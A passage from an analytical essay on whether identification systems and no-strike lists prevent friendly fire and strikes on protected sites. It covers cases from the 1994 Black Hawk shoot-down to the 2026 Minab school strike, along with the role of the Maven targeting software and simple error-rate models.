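Now suppose that the recommender proposed 4 of the 10 because a database labels them as military buildings, and that the no-strike list comes from the same database. The list does not contain those 4, so they all get through. The list still catches 95 per cent of the other 6 and lets 0.3 through. The total is 4.3, more than eight times as many as before, although nobody has changed the program or its rules. In general:

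missed vetoes = N × p × [s + (1 − s) × m]

N is the number of recommendations, p is the share that are protected sites, s is the share of those sites recommended because of an error the list also contains, and m is the list's miss rate for the other protected sites. With the numbers above, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.01 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 4.3.

Making the list more complete hardly helps unless the shared errors are also corrected. If m fell from 5 to 1 per cent, missed vetoes would drop only from 4.3 to about 4.1. A second check, based on a different source, that caught three out of every four sites the list let through would leave about 1.1. That source could be as ordinary as a business directory, one of which listed the school that an American missile hit at Minab.

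An independent source can be hard to find. According to Völkerrechtsblog, citing the New York Times, officers who find that a Defense Intelligence Agency record is out of date are supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. That agency also uses Maven to highlight areas of interest to its analysts. The photographs are new evidence, but if the software determines which ones an analyst looks at, an error in its data could affect both the original assessment and the check on it.

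The number of missed vetoes grows in proportion to the number of recommendations if the error rates stay the same:

| Recommendations | Protected sites among them | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| 13,000 | 130 | 6.5 | 55.9 |

The last row uses the number of targets that the White House said US forces struck in the first 38 days in Iran. The error rates are invented, so 55.9 is not an estimate for that war.

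In practice the error rates would probably get worse with volume, because people have less time for each target. Ten analysts working eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes to review the targets that the list has passed, which is about 48 minutes each at 100 recommendations a day and less than 10 at 500. If they catch 80 per cent of the remaining protected sites in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, the number that get past both the list and the analysts rises from 0.086 a day, or about one every twelve days, to 1.29 a day, a fifteenfold increase from five times as many recommendations. Hiring forty more analysts would restore the 48 minutes per target, but 0.43 protected sites a day would still get through, five times as many as at the slower pace.

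## Have identification systems prevented friendly fire?

Friendly fire still occurs between forces that carry identification equipment. Investigators have published much about shoot-downs in 1994, 2003 and 2024, but much less is public about one in 2026. To prevent a shoot-down, a friendly aircraft's transponder reply must reach the interrogator, be matched to the right track, and reach a person or rule that acts on it before the missile is launched. This process failed at a different step in each case.

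### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which protected Iraqi Kurds and barred Iraqi aircraft from the area. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, re-examined the Air Force's investigation and corrected part of it.

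The helicopters could identify themselves in several modes. Mode I was a general signal with 32 possible codes, Mode II identified the individual aircraft, and Mode IV, also written as Mode 4, was encrypted. The operation used one Mode I code inside the no-fly zone and another outside it. The Black Hawks were inside the zone but using the code for outside it. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

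The general who led the Air Force investigation concluded that this wrong code explained why the F-15s received no Mode I reply. An Air Force task force later found that the code, though a mistake, did not explain the missing reply, and GAO agreed. With the settings that the lead pilot described for some of his queries, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code.

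Nobody has explained the failure of the encrypted mode, Mode IV, either. The lead pilot's first query brought a friendly reply that lasted about a second. He tried twice more and his wingman tried once, but neither got a reply. The lead pilot later attributed the brief reply to an anomaly in his equipment.

The investigating general listed several possible causes. The pilots may have selected the wrong mode, or their interrogators may have mishandled the signals. The helicopters may have had the wrong codes, though the Army's commander in Europe objected that no evidence supported this. Replies from two helicopters flying close together may have garbled each other, or mountains may have come between the fighters and the low-flying helicopters. Tests a few days later found that the lead fighter's equipment worked, but the wingman's could not display Mode IV test signals. The crash destroyed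 one helicopter's transponder. A laboratory established that the other had been switched on, but not whether it was fully working.

How much that one reply should have counted depends on why the other three queries failed. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example for radio queries, that a friend gives a valid reply 98 per cent of the time and an enemy appears to do so 0.1 per cent of the time. If the three failures were independent, one reply and three silences would be about 127 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, because a friend would hardly ever fail three times by chance. If one ridge blocked all three queries, they count as a single silence, and the same result is about 20 times as likely from a friend. The pilots could not easily tell which calculation applied, so they needed someone with a different view.

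An AWACS radar aircraft flying over Turkey received friendly identification signals from the helicopters. Its tapes contain Mode I and Mode II replies that were intermittent from about seven minutes before the shoot-down, then more frequent, then unbroken for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. The F-15 pilots had twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS. Its crew knew that the Black Hawks had entered the area, but nobody aboard told the pilots.

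The safeguards that did not depend on radio codes also failed. Under the operation's rules, no other aircraft should have entered the zone before the fighters had searched it, so the pilots had little reason to expect friendly aircraft. The daily flight schedule listed the Black Hawks as flying "as required", without times. The helicopters were on a different radio frequency, so they could not hear the fighters.

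Each pilot then made one pass to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot looked at them for three or four seconds and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried external fuel tanks, for armed Iraqi Hinds. His wingman looked at them for two or three seconds, could not identify them, and did not say so. Standing orders required the pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to a commander's representative aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop an engagement. They did not contact him. He had heard the intercept but did not expect them to fire so quickly. Officials told GAO that there was no need to hurry, since the fighters could have refueled over Turkey and returned before the helicopters left the zone.

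Within days, commanders began to require spoken confirmation that each aircraft had passed a Mode IV check before it entered the zone. They also put the helicopters' flight times on the schedule, gave them radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on their rotor blades.

### Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq

In 2003, the Army's Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no general air-defence role. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot crews also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on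 a Patriot battery.

The case with the most public detail involved a British Tornado on the night of 22 March. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis, summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was descending to an airbase in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery queried the aircraft but received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

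The inquiry found no sign that the Tornado had answered any identification query during the mission. Its Mode 4 equipment had passed a ground check, and the evidence indicated that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had failed, most likely because it lost power. Investigators also discovered that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew could follow the procedures for an aircraft without working identification only if they knew about the fault.

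The same fault probably contributed to the Tornado's loss in two ways. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of an identification reply, so the missing reply helped to get the aircraft classified as a missile. It also left no friendly reply to correct the classification. In the inquiry's view, a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

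The battery's classification rules were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry said they should have matched the threats known to be in Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the crew had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The crew had no data link to headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. According to McCarthy, the inquiry thought the software might have reclassified the track if the crew had waited.

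The Royal Air Force did not blame the Patriot soldiers. Its commander recommended a query-and-reply check of every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Either could have revealed an unknown fault, though the check could have caught only a fault that had already occurred.

Much less is public about the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board kept its full report classified. According to its public summary, Patriot misidentified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second was the F/A-18. The summary does not explain how a system built to recognise ballistic missiles mistook a fighter for one, or state whether the jet answered a query.

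The pilot of an American F-16 attacked the battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. A Patriot's interrogator identifies friendly aircraft to the battery, but it does not identify the battery to aircraft, so Mode 4 could not have protected the soldiers on the ground even if it had worked perfectly.

Besides Mode 4, the board blamed the batteries' largely automatic operation, which suits a defence against a heavy missile attack but not a war in which nearly every aircraft was friendly. It wanted operators to have more control, and it wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft so that their protection did not depend entirely on a radio reply.

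A rough calculation shows why the board worried about even very rare errors. If each of about 60 batteries had observed each of about 41,000 coalition sorties once, there would have been 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million encounters. At an error rate of one in a million,

expected wrongful engagements = 2,460,000 × 0.000001 ≈ 2.5

The chance of engaging at least one friendly aircraft would be 1 − e^(−2.46), or about 91 per cent. Patriot crews in fact engaged two. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 23 million to reduce this chance to 10 per cent.

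The number of encounters is only a rough guess. No battery could see the whole country, but a battery might have seen the same aircraft several times. The risk of error also varied between flights, and was far higher than average for an aircraft with a failed transponder descending towards a battery with no data link.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One jet went down after its two crew members ejected. The other missile missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reports that the cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

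The ship's IFF and Link 16 equipment had been failing for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats an unsourced claim that the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. If that is right, the crew would have had trouble keeping track of what was working.

A change of watch in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, made this worse. It happened while the jets were on their way back. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF system had malfunctioned, so they saw the jets as unknown contacts. Investigators described the crew's assumption that IFF and Link 16 were working as "expectation and false belief" (Air Force Times). The watch therefore had no reason to discount a missing reply, even though it meant almost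 nothing that night.

The radar on an E-2D, the carrier's airborne early-warning aircraft, also had a fault while a helicopter landing was limiting the Gettysburg's own radar coverage. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Its officers had not helped plan that night's strikes on Yemen, and The Aviationist quotes the investigators as finding that members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

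Even so, the Navy concluded that the crew had enough information to hold fire. According to the Washington Times, investigators cited "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. The Navy censored much of the investigation, so the full list is not public. Some of the evidence has emerged elsewhere, including the earlier IFF reply and the radar emissions that Kevin Eyer described in Station HYPO. A military lawyer in the strike group also noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friends, on a contact that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times dates this to 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the minute the firing began, so it came too late to prevent the first shot.

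A voice then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order anyone to cease fire.

Accounts differ on how much the equipment contributed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up insistently when they think something is wrong) on the cruiser. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, although it also reports the IFF malfunction. TWZ quotes the investigators listing the deficient condition of IFF and the Link 16 position messages among the circumstances.

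The accounts are consistent if the Navy meant that the captain should not have fired even with faulty equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised sailors throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. The captain lost his command about a month after the incident. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives.

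On Aegis ships the Mode 5 check is a hard veto, yet it did not stop either missile. The public evidence suggests that valid replies were not reliably reaching the ship's combat system, so the veto was not triggered. Because the crew believed the equipment was working, the absence of a veto looked to them like permission to fire.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On 1–2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. According to press reports, a Kuwaiti pilot shot them down, and interfering signals may have contributed. No final official investigation appears to be public, so it is still unknown which part of the identification process failed.

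If one pilot did shoot down all three jets, separate transponder faults are an unlikely explanation. If each transponder independently failed to reply 2 per cent of the time, all three would be silent in only 8 cases out of a million. A shared cause would be far more likely, such as a fault in the Kuwaiti fighter's interrogator, a missing key, or interference across the area. The pilot may also never have sent a query, or may have misunderstood the replies. An investigation would need to test each of these possibilities, because new transponders would fix none of them.

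### Would a hard veto have stopped these shots?

The simplest friendly-fire veto forbids firing at anything that has just given a valid reply. It would have had little effect in the six incidents.

| Incident | What is known of the friend's signal | Where the chain broke | Would the veto have stopped the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | One brief reply to a fighter, steady replies to the AWACS | AWACS crew did not pass on the information; cause of the fighters' failed queries unknown | Only if it remembered the brief reply or used the AWACS data |
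| Tornado, 2003 | No reply on record | Aircraft's transponder, probably a loss of power | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not public | Software classified it as a ballistic missile; the rest is not public | Unknown |
| Patriot battery, 2003 | No reply system for this situation | Pilot took the battery for an enemy site | No |
| F/A-18s, 2024 | Replies did not reliably reach the crew's display | Between the IFF equipment and the combat system | The ship had the veto, and it did not stop the shots |
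| F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

The table is biased against the veto because it would not include an incident in which the veto worked. It still helps show which changes might have mattered.

One change would be to make the veto last longer. After one valid reply, the software could treat a track as friendly for several minutes, as long as the radar did not lose it. This might have saved the Black Hawks, since the lead pilot did briefly receive a friendly reply. But if a reply were attached to an enemy's track by mistake, the veto would protect that enemy for the whole period. That risk would be much harder to accept for a ship with a cruise missile a minute away than it was for fighters facing slow helicopters that posed no threat to them.

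The system could also test itself before anyone treats a missing reply as a sign that an aircraft is not friendly. The software could regularly query an aircraft the crew knows is friendly, such as one on the carrier's deck with its transponder on. If that aircraft did not show up as friendly, the system would mark the identification check as unavailable and require other evidence before a shot at an unknown track. This would have been most useful on the Gettysburg, where the new watch thought the system worked. It would not have detected the Tornado's fault, which was in the aircraft.

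The AWACS case calls for a different remedy. The crew's silence would have mattered less if the radar aircraft had automatically sent every friendly reply to the fighters' displays. Modern data links are meant to do this, but thirty years later Link 16 outages on the Gettysburg removed that protection.

### How common is friendly fire?

Friendly shoot-downs are rare compared with the number of flights. In the 2003 war, Patriot crews engaged two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. In northern Iraq, coalition crews had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident before the Black Hawks were shot down. In the Red Sea, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to an investigation chart cited by Air Force Times. TWZ reports that more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting.

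These numbers weaken the idea that identification equipment is useless, but they do not show how many lives it saved. Most of the 41,000 sorties never looked like a missile heading for a battery, and Patriot crews had no orders to shoot at ordinary aircraft, so Mode 4 made little difference to those flights. The useful denominator is the number of friendly aircraft that came close enough to being shot for a Mode 4 reply to matter, and nobody has published that.

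Friendly fire looks much more common when measured as a share of losses. According to McCarthy, the Tornado was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the 2003 war, so friendly fire caused all of the force's aircraft losses. By the Pentagon's count, it also caused roughly a quarter of American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. Most of those victims were soldiers on the ground, whom an aircraft's transponder could not have protected.

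Friendly fire's share of losses depends on how many people the enemy kills as well as on how often friends shoot one another. If friendly fire kills 20 people in a war and the enemy kills 980, the share is 2 per cent. If the enemy kills only 80, the same 20 deaths are 20 per cent. An armed force that became much better at surviving enemy fire would therefore seem to have a worse friendly-fire problem even if it made no more mistakes than before. Wrongful engagements per encounter would be a better measure of identification systems, but armed forces rarely know the number of encounters.

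Deaths are also a poor measure of how many errors occurred. The 1994 shoot-down killed 26 people and the two Patriot engagements killed three. The Gettysburg's missiles killed nobody, because one crew ejected and the other missile missed, but its veto failed for two jets within a minute or so.

Official counts of friendly fire miss some cases. The official record of one air battle in the Vietnam War attributes the loss of an American F-4 to an enemy MiG. Some pilots suspected that another F-4 had shot it down by mistake, and in the mid-1990s an Air Force Reserve colonel concluded that this was very probable, though his evidence was circumstantial. If he was right, the record is wrong about both the cause of the loss and the MiG kill credited to an American crew. More such cases probably went unrecorded in older wars, which had no radar tapes and have fewer surviving witnesses. A rising official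 rate could mean that investigators have become better at finding mistakes.

### Has better identification lowered the rate?

The case for better identification rests mainly on how the equipment works and on trials. The RAF inquiry judged that one valid reply would have saved the Tornado. The Pentagon's testers found in 2011 that Mode 5 was a significant improvement on Mode 4. Equipment that recognises more friendly forces probably saves some of them.

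Combat records do not allow a clean comparison of identification systems. In 2003 the shooters were land batteries using Mode 4 among thousands of coalition aircraft, and in 2024 the shooter was a ship with Mode 5 defending a carrier at night. Any difference in their records could come from the equipment, the kind of attack, the training or the number of friendly aircraft nearby. Also, after the 1994 shoot-down, the Defense Department and the Air Force took hundreds of corrective actions, according to GAO, so nobody could credit a later improvement to the Mode 4 checks alone.

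The small number of incidents also makes it hard to tell whether identification systems have prevented friendly fire. Suppose that old equipment leads to an average of two friendly shoot-downs per war, and that new equipment halves this to one. If incidents occur independently, the chance of a war without any is e^(−2), or 14 per cent, with the old equipment and e^(−1), or 37 per cent, with the new. Such a war is a little under three times as likely with the new equipment, so it would be only weak evidence that the equipment works. Even a tenfold improvement would leave about one war in five with at least one incident.

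A single shoot-down does not prove that new equipment has failed. The Gettysburg incident is strong evidence that a particular connection between IFF and the combat system was unreliable, because investigators found the fault and a Navy officer said it existed across the fleet. It does not show whether Mode 5 has reduced the number of mistaken shots overall.

### Why prevented shootings leave few records

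A missile that hits friendly forces leaves wreckage and witnesses and leads to a board of inquiry, but when identification works there is usually nothing to investigate. The reply marks the track as friendly on the screen and the crew turn to something else. Often nobody has considered firing by then, so no one can later say that the reply prevented a shot.

Most of the near misses that became public did so because of a later or simultaneous disaster. A week before the Black Hawk shoot-down, F-15 pilots in the same operation prepared to attack an Iraqi aircraft that they thought was in the no-fly zone. The commander's representative aboard the AWACS determined that it was outside the zone and ordered them to stop. They ignored him at first. The target was an enemy aircraft, but a human veto still prevented the shot. Operations staff responded with a spoken directive to the F-15 detachment,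 and the board that investigated the Black Hawk shoot-down never learned of the incident. It became public because GAO interviewed more than 160 people after the shoot-down, which killed 26.

The third jet in the Red Sea is a similar case. The Gettysburg's crew had targeted it, but something kept them from firing. The public would probably never have heard about it if the first jet had not been lost.

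Armed forces could collect this evidence deliberately, most easily in exercises, where the organisers know who is friendly and a mistaken shot hurts nobody. A Patriot crew could work through the same recorded traffic with and without identification replies, and the organisers could count the friendly aircraft the crew engaged each time. The Defense Science Board noted that exercises had already exposed the weakness of Mode 4, so at least some of this evidence exists.

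A weapon system that sends an automatic query just before launch could record every launch that a friendly reply blocked. On an Aegis ship, each record would mean that someone had ordered a shot at a track that then identified itself as a friend. No public count of these blocks is known.

A count of blocked recommendations would still overstate the lives saved, because other safeguards might have stopped some of the shots. Suppose a target recommender proposes 60 friendly vehicles and aircraft in a year and the identification check blocks 57 of them. If an officer, a radio call or a second look would have caught 90 per cent of the 57 anyway, the check prevented about six shootings. If the officers had come to trust the recommender and would have caught only half, it prevented about 28. The command could estimate the check's effect by sometimes withholding the identification result in exercises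 and recording how many friendly targets its officers would have approved for attack.

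## Have no-strike lists kept protected places from being hit?

No-strike lists have probably saved many hospitals and schools, but nearly all the public evidence concerns those that were hit. As with friendly aircraft, a prevented strike seldom leaves a record outsiders can read, while the bombing of a hospital leads to an inquiry.

A no-strike list can fail because an entry is missing or wrong, because a correct entry never reaches the people planning or firing, or because the attacker disregards it. A program that enforced the list might have helped a crew that never saw a correct entry, but it could not have fixed a wrong one.

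### An embassy at its old address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the building the planners had chosen, which they had mistaken for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency.

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. The CIA had proposed the target but knew only its street address. An officer estimated the position from maps by comparing house numbers on nearby streets, and chose a building a few hundred metres from the right one.

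Staff then compared the target with databases of places to avoid. The embassy had moved across the city in 1996, but the databases still had its old address, so the comparison found no conflict. Some American officials had visited the new embassy, but nobody had entered its address in the databases. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* cites the bombing as an early example of the danger of old target data.

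If the no-strike list had given the embassy's correct location, checking the target against it would have exposed the CIA's mistake, because the bombs' coordinates would have matched the entry. The list had the wrong location, so a hard veto would have allowed the strike, just as the staff did.

### A school recorded as a naval base

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century by child casualties. Bloomberg's sources count two missiles, while Just Security counts three.

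The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, Iranians separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. They put up a fence, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. The school also had a website, according to the Reuters investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard.

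The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command (Centcom) reportedly used that label to prepare the strike. An American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site looked different, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

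Press reports also blame old satellite pictures. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says they were seven years old, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says they did not show the school. These details are hard to reconcile, because seven-year-old pictures would date from about 2019, and commercial images show the dividing walls by 2017 and a football pitch and bright paint by 2018. Either the pictures were older or poorer than reported, or someone failed to recognise the school in them. A rule about the age of pictures would help in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

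Some existing checks might have revealed the error. The Decoder describes an optional procedure, target vetting, that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it isn't known whether Centcom used it for Minab. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who received the DIA's label would have had no reason to see a problem.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not take part in the review. Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. The specialists' involvement was not mandatory, but it had become routine. The officials could not say whether the specialists would have caught the mistake, but they usually map the civilians around a target, so they would have had a reason to study the neighbourhood.

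### What Maven contributed

The site was already falsely classified as an IRGC facility when Centcom personnel entered it into Maven with other potential targets. Maven then included it among the targets it recommended for the first day. People involved in the inquiry said Maven did in several minutes much of the list preparation that used to take staff hours.

Some Centcom personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the investigators do not know why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said the government was responsible for data quality.

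These claims are compatible. The software may have worked as designed while its users skipped a check they thought it had already done. This would be a form of automation bias, but the users would have been trusting a function that, according to Palantir, the software did not have.

The public evidence does not show whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The label was older than the software, and Albergotti's sources said fixed targets came largely from lists compiled over decades. Staff preparing the target by hand might have made the same mistake, but they would have spent longer on it, and one of them might have looked at the site. Just Security suggests that a tool like Maven may have given the error a "false aura of analytical confidence" if it took in the old code without verifying it.

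The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Centcom declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the strike. Amnesty International (2026) notes that Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that month that his forces were using AI to process large amounts of data for the operations. His statement does not establish whether AI had a role in this strike.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but it's unclear how many, or whether any concerned a protected place. The feature can also check only the records it has access to, so it could have compared the 2019 note with the IRGC label only if somebody had connected the two systems.

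### The inquiries

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. A preliminary review found by early March that American forces were probably responsible, and a full investigation began that month. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, cites CNN for the claim that the military had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

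In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon personnel that the report would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the deadline would not apply while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly released the report by early December.

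The findings on Centcom's reliance on Maven come from unnamed officials who described an unpublished report. Satellite images or other news organisations separately support several details, including the false label and the changes to the building, but not the account of what staff expected from Maven.

A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had strayed. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning website Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" in targeting the building.

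*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This doesn't contradict the officials' story, since a report of a commander at "the base" could have led planners to the mislabelled building. But it means Minab may have involved two errors, and an updated label would have corrected only one. The mission said the Americans had failed to verify the information adequately.

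Just Security had argued, while the Pentagon's inquiry was still at an early stage, that the strike probably violated the duty to verify targets, but that an error from old data fell well short of the crime of *intentionally* attacking civilian objects. The mission based its finding on a different crime, launching an indiscriminate attack, and on recklessness. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the law requires and partly about whether the people responsible knew there was a substantial risk, a question the Pentagon's records could help to answer.

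Harici, a Turkish news site, cites unnamed sources as saying that the database used to develop targets already displayed automatic warnings about obsolete intelligence, and that a senior officer had to approve adding a target to a strike list. The report is second-hand, and it isn't clear whether a warning appeared for the school. If one did, and an officer approved the target anyway, that would support the mission's case.

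Counts of the dead also differ. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175, and the UN human rights chief gave a reported 168 (OHCHR, 2026). The Minab prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the same total, based on reporting by Drop Site News, an American outlet that interviewed families and rescuers.

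The monitoring group Airwars (2026) identified victims by name where it could and recorded at least 157 deaths, which differs from the prosecutor's total by one. Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children is three higher than the prosecutor's. But Iranian officials had not settled on the lower total. In November, Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Iranian state media, again gave 168 dead, including 123 children. Harici's figure of 168 children and 14 teachers is probably a misreading of that total.

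### Which rule would have stopped the Minab strike?

A veto based on the no-strike list would almost certainly not have stopped the strike, because the database recorded the site as military. The list is not public, and a duplicate entry for the school may have existed. If so, comparing positions would have found it, but no account of the inquiry mentions such a match.

The collateral-damage estimate would normally have left out the people inside the building, because planners thought it was a military target. Airwars says the missiles also hit an adjacent pharmacy, and the prosecutor's list includes a technician from a nearby clinic. If the database held a record of the clinic, the estimate may have included it. That could have led planners to use a smaller weapon or attack at night, when the classrooms would have been empty. Nobody has published the estimate, so this is speculation.

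A rule about old evidence would have had a better chance of preventing the strike. A seven-year-old picture is far past the Joint Staff's 90-day limit for collateral estimates. Software could keep a fixed target off a strike list until an analyst had recorded looking at a recent picture. This would not correct the label by itself, but an analyst would have had to look at a recent picture of the site, which by then had a painted playground.

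The delay would have been manageable. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,000 or so targets hit in the first 24 hours would have taken 250 hours, or ten hours for 25 analysts. The staff also had more than the last few days to do it. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer quoted by Reuters, said that Centcom would have had a longstanding list of potential targets in case of war with Iran.

Another possible rule would compare each target with public maps and business directories, and hold the strike if any of them showed a school, clinic or place of worship there. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour an automatic check like this, with a person reviewing each discrepancy. It would have worked at Minab if it had included the right sources. But an enemy could add false entries to protect a headquarters, so a command would probably want a match to hold the strike for review rather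 than forbid it.

### Correct entries that nobody consulted

American aircraft bombed Red Cross warehouses in Kabul on October 16, 2001, and again on October 26. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it had told the United States where its facilities were, and the warehouses had red crosses on their roofs. After the first attack, the Pentagon said it had not known the Red Cross was using the buildings. After the second, it blamed human error in the targeting process.

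The Pentagon must have known about the warehouses by the 26th, because it had discussed them in public ten days earlier. It did not specify the human error in its statement. Somebody may have failed to add the warehouses to the list, or planners may not have consulted the list. A veto would have helped only if the warehouses were on it.

The hospital at Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, is a clearer example. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical aid organisation that ran it, had given the US military its coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship circled the hospital and fired on the main building for about half an hour, killing 42 people.

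Centcom's investigation, published in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the no-strike list in the aircraft's systems. A fault then cut off the aircraft's electronic messages, so nobody could send the list during the flight. Forces on the ground wanted the crew to hit a government building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates they gave led to an open field, so the crew searched for a building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital.

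In November 2015, General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, had disclosed another failure. About a minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters had the list, with the hospital's coordinates on it, but nobody there realised they matched.

Software would have been most useful at that point, because a person under pressure may not recognise a string of digits, but a program can compare a position with every entry on a long list in a fraction of a second. Headquarters would still have had to enter the coordinates and warn the crew within a minute. A copy of the list aboard the aircraft, connected to the guns, would have avoided both steps, but only if somebody had loaded it before the hurried take-off. If the program treated a missing list as "no match", the veto would still have failed at Kunduz.

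Stopping an attack that has started is much slower. MSF staff telephoned American forces about 12 minutes after the firing began. The command took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

Some of the Kunduz evidence counts against relying on software alone. The hospital had a distinctive shape, and the crew saw no hostile activity there. People on the aircraft doubted aloud that they had the right building but did not press the point far enough to stop the attack. If the crew had called it off, the hospital would have been saved without any database.

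### Notified but still struck

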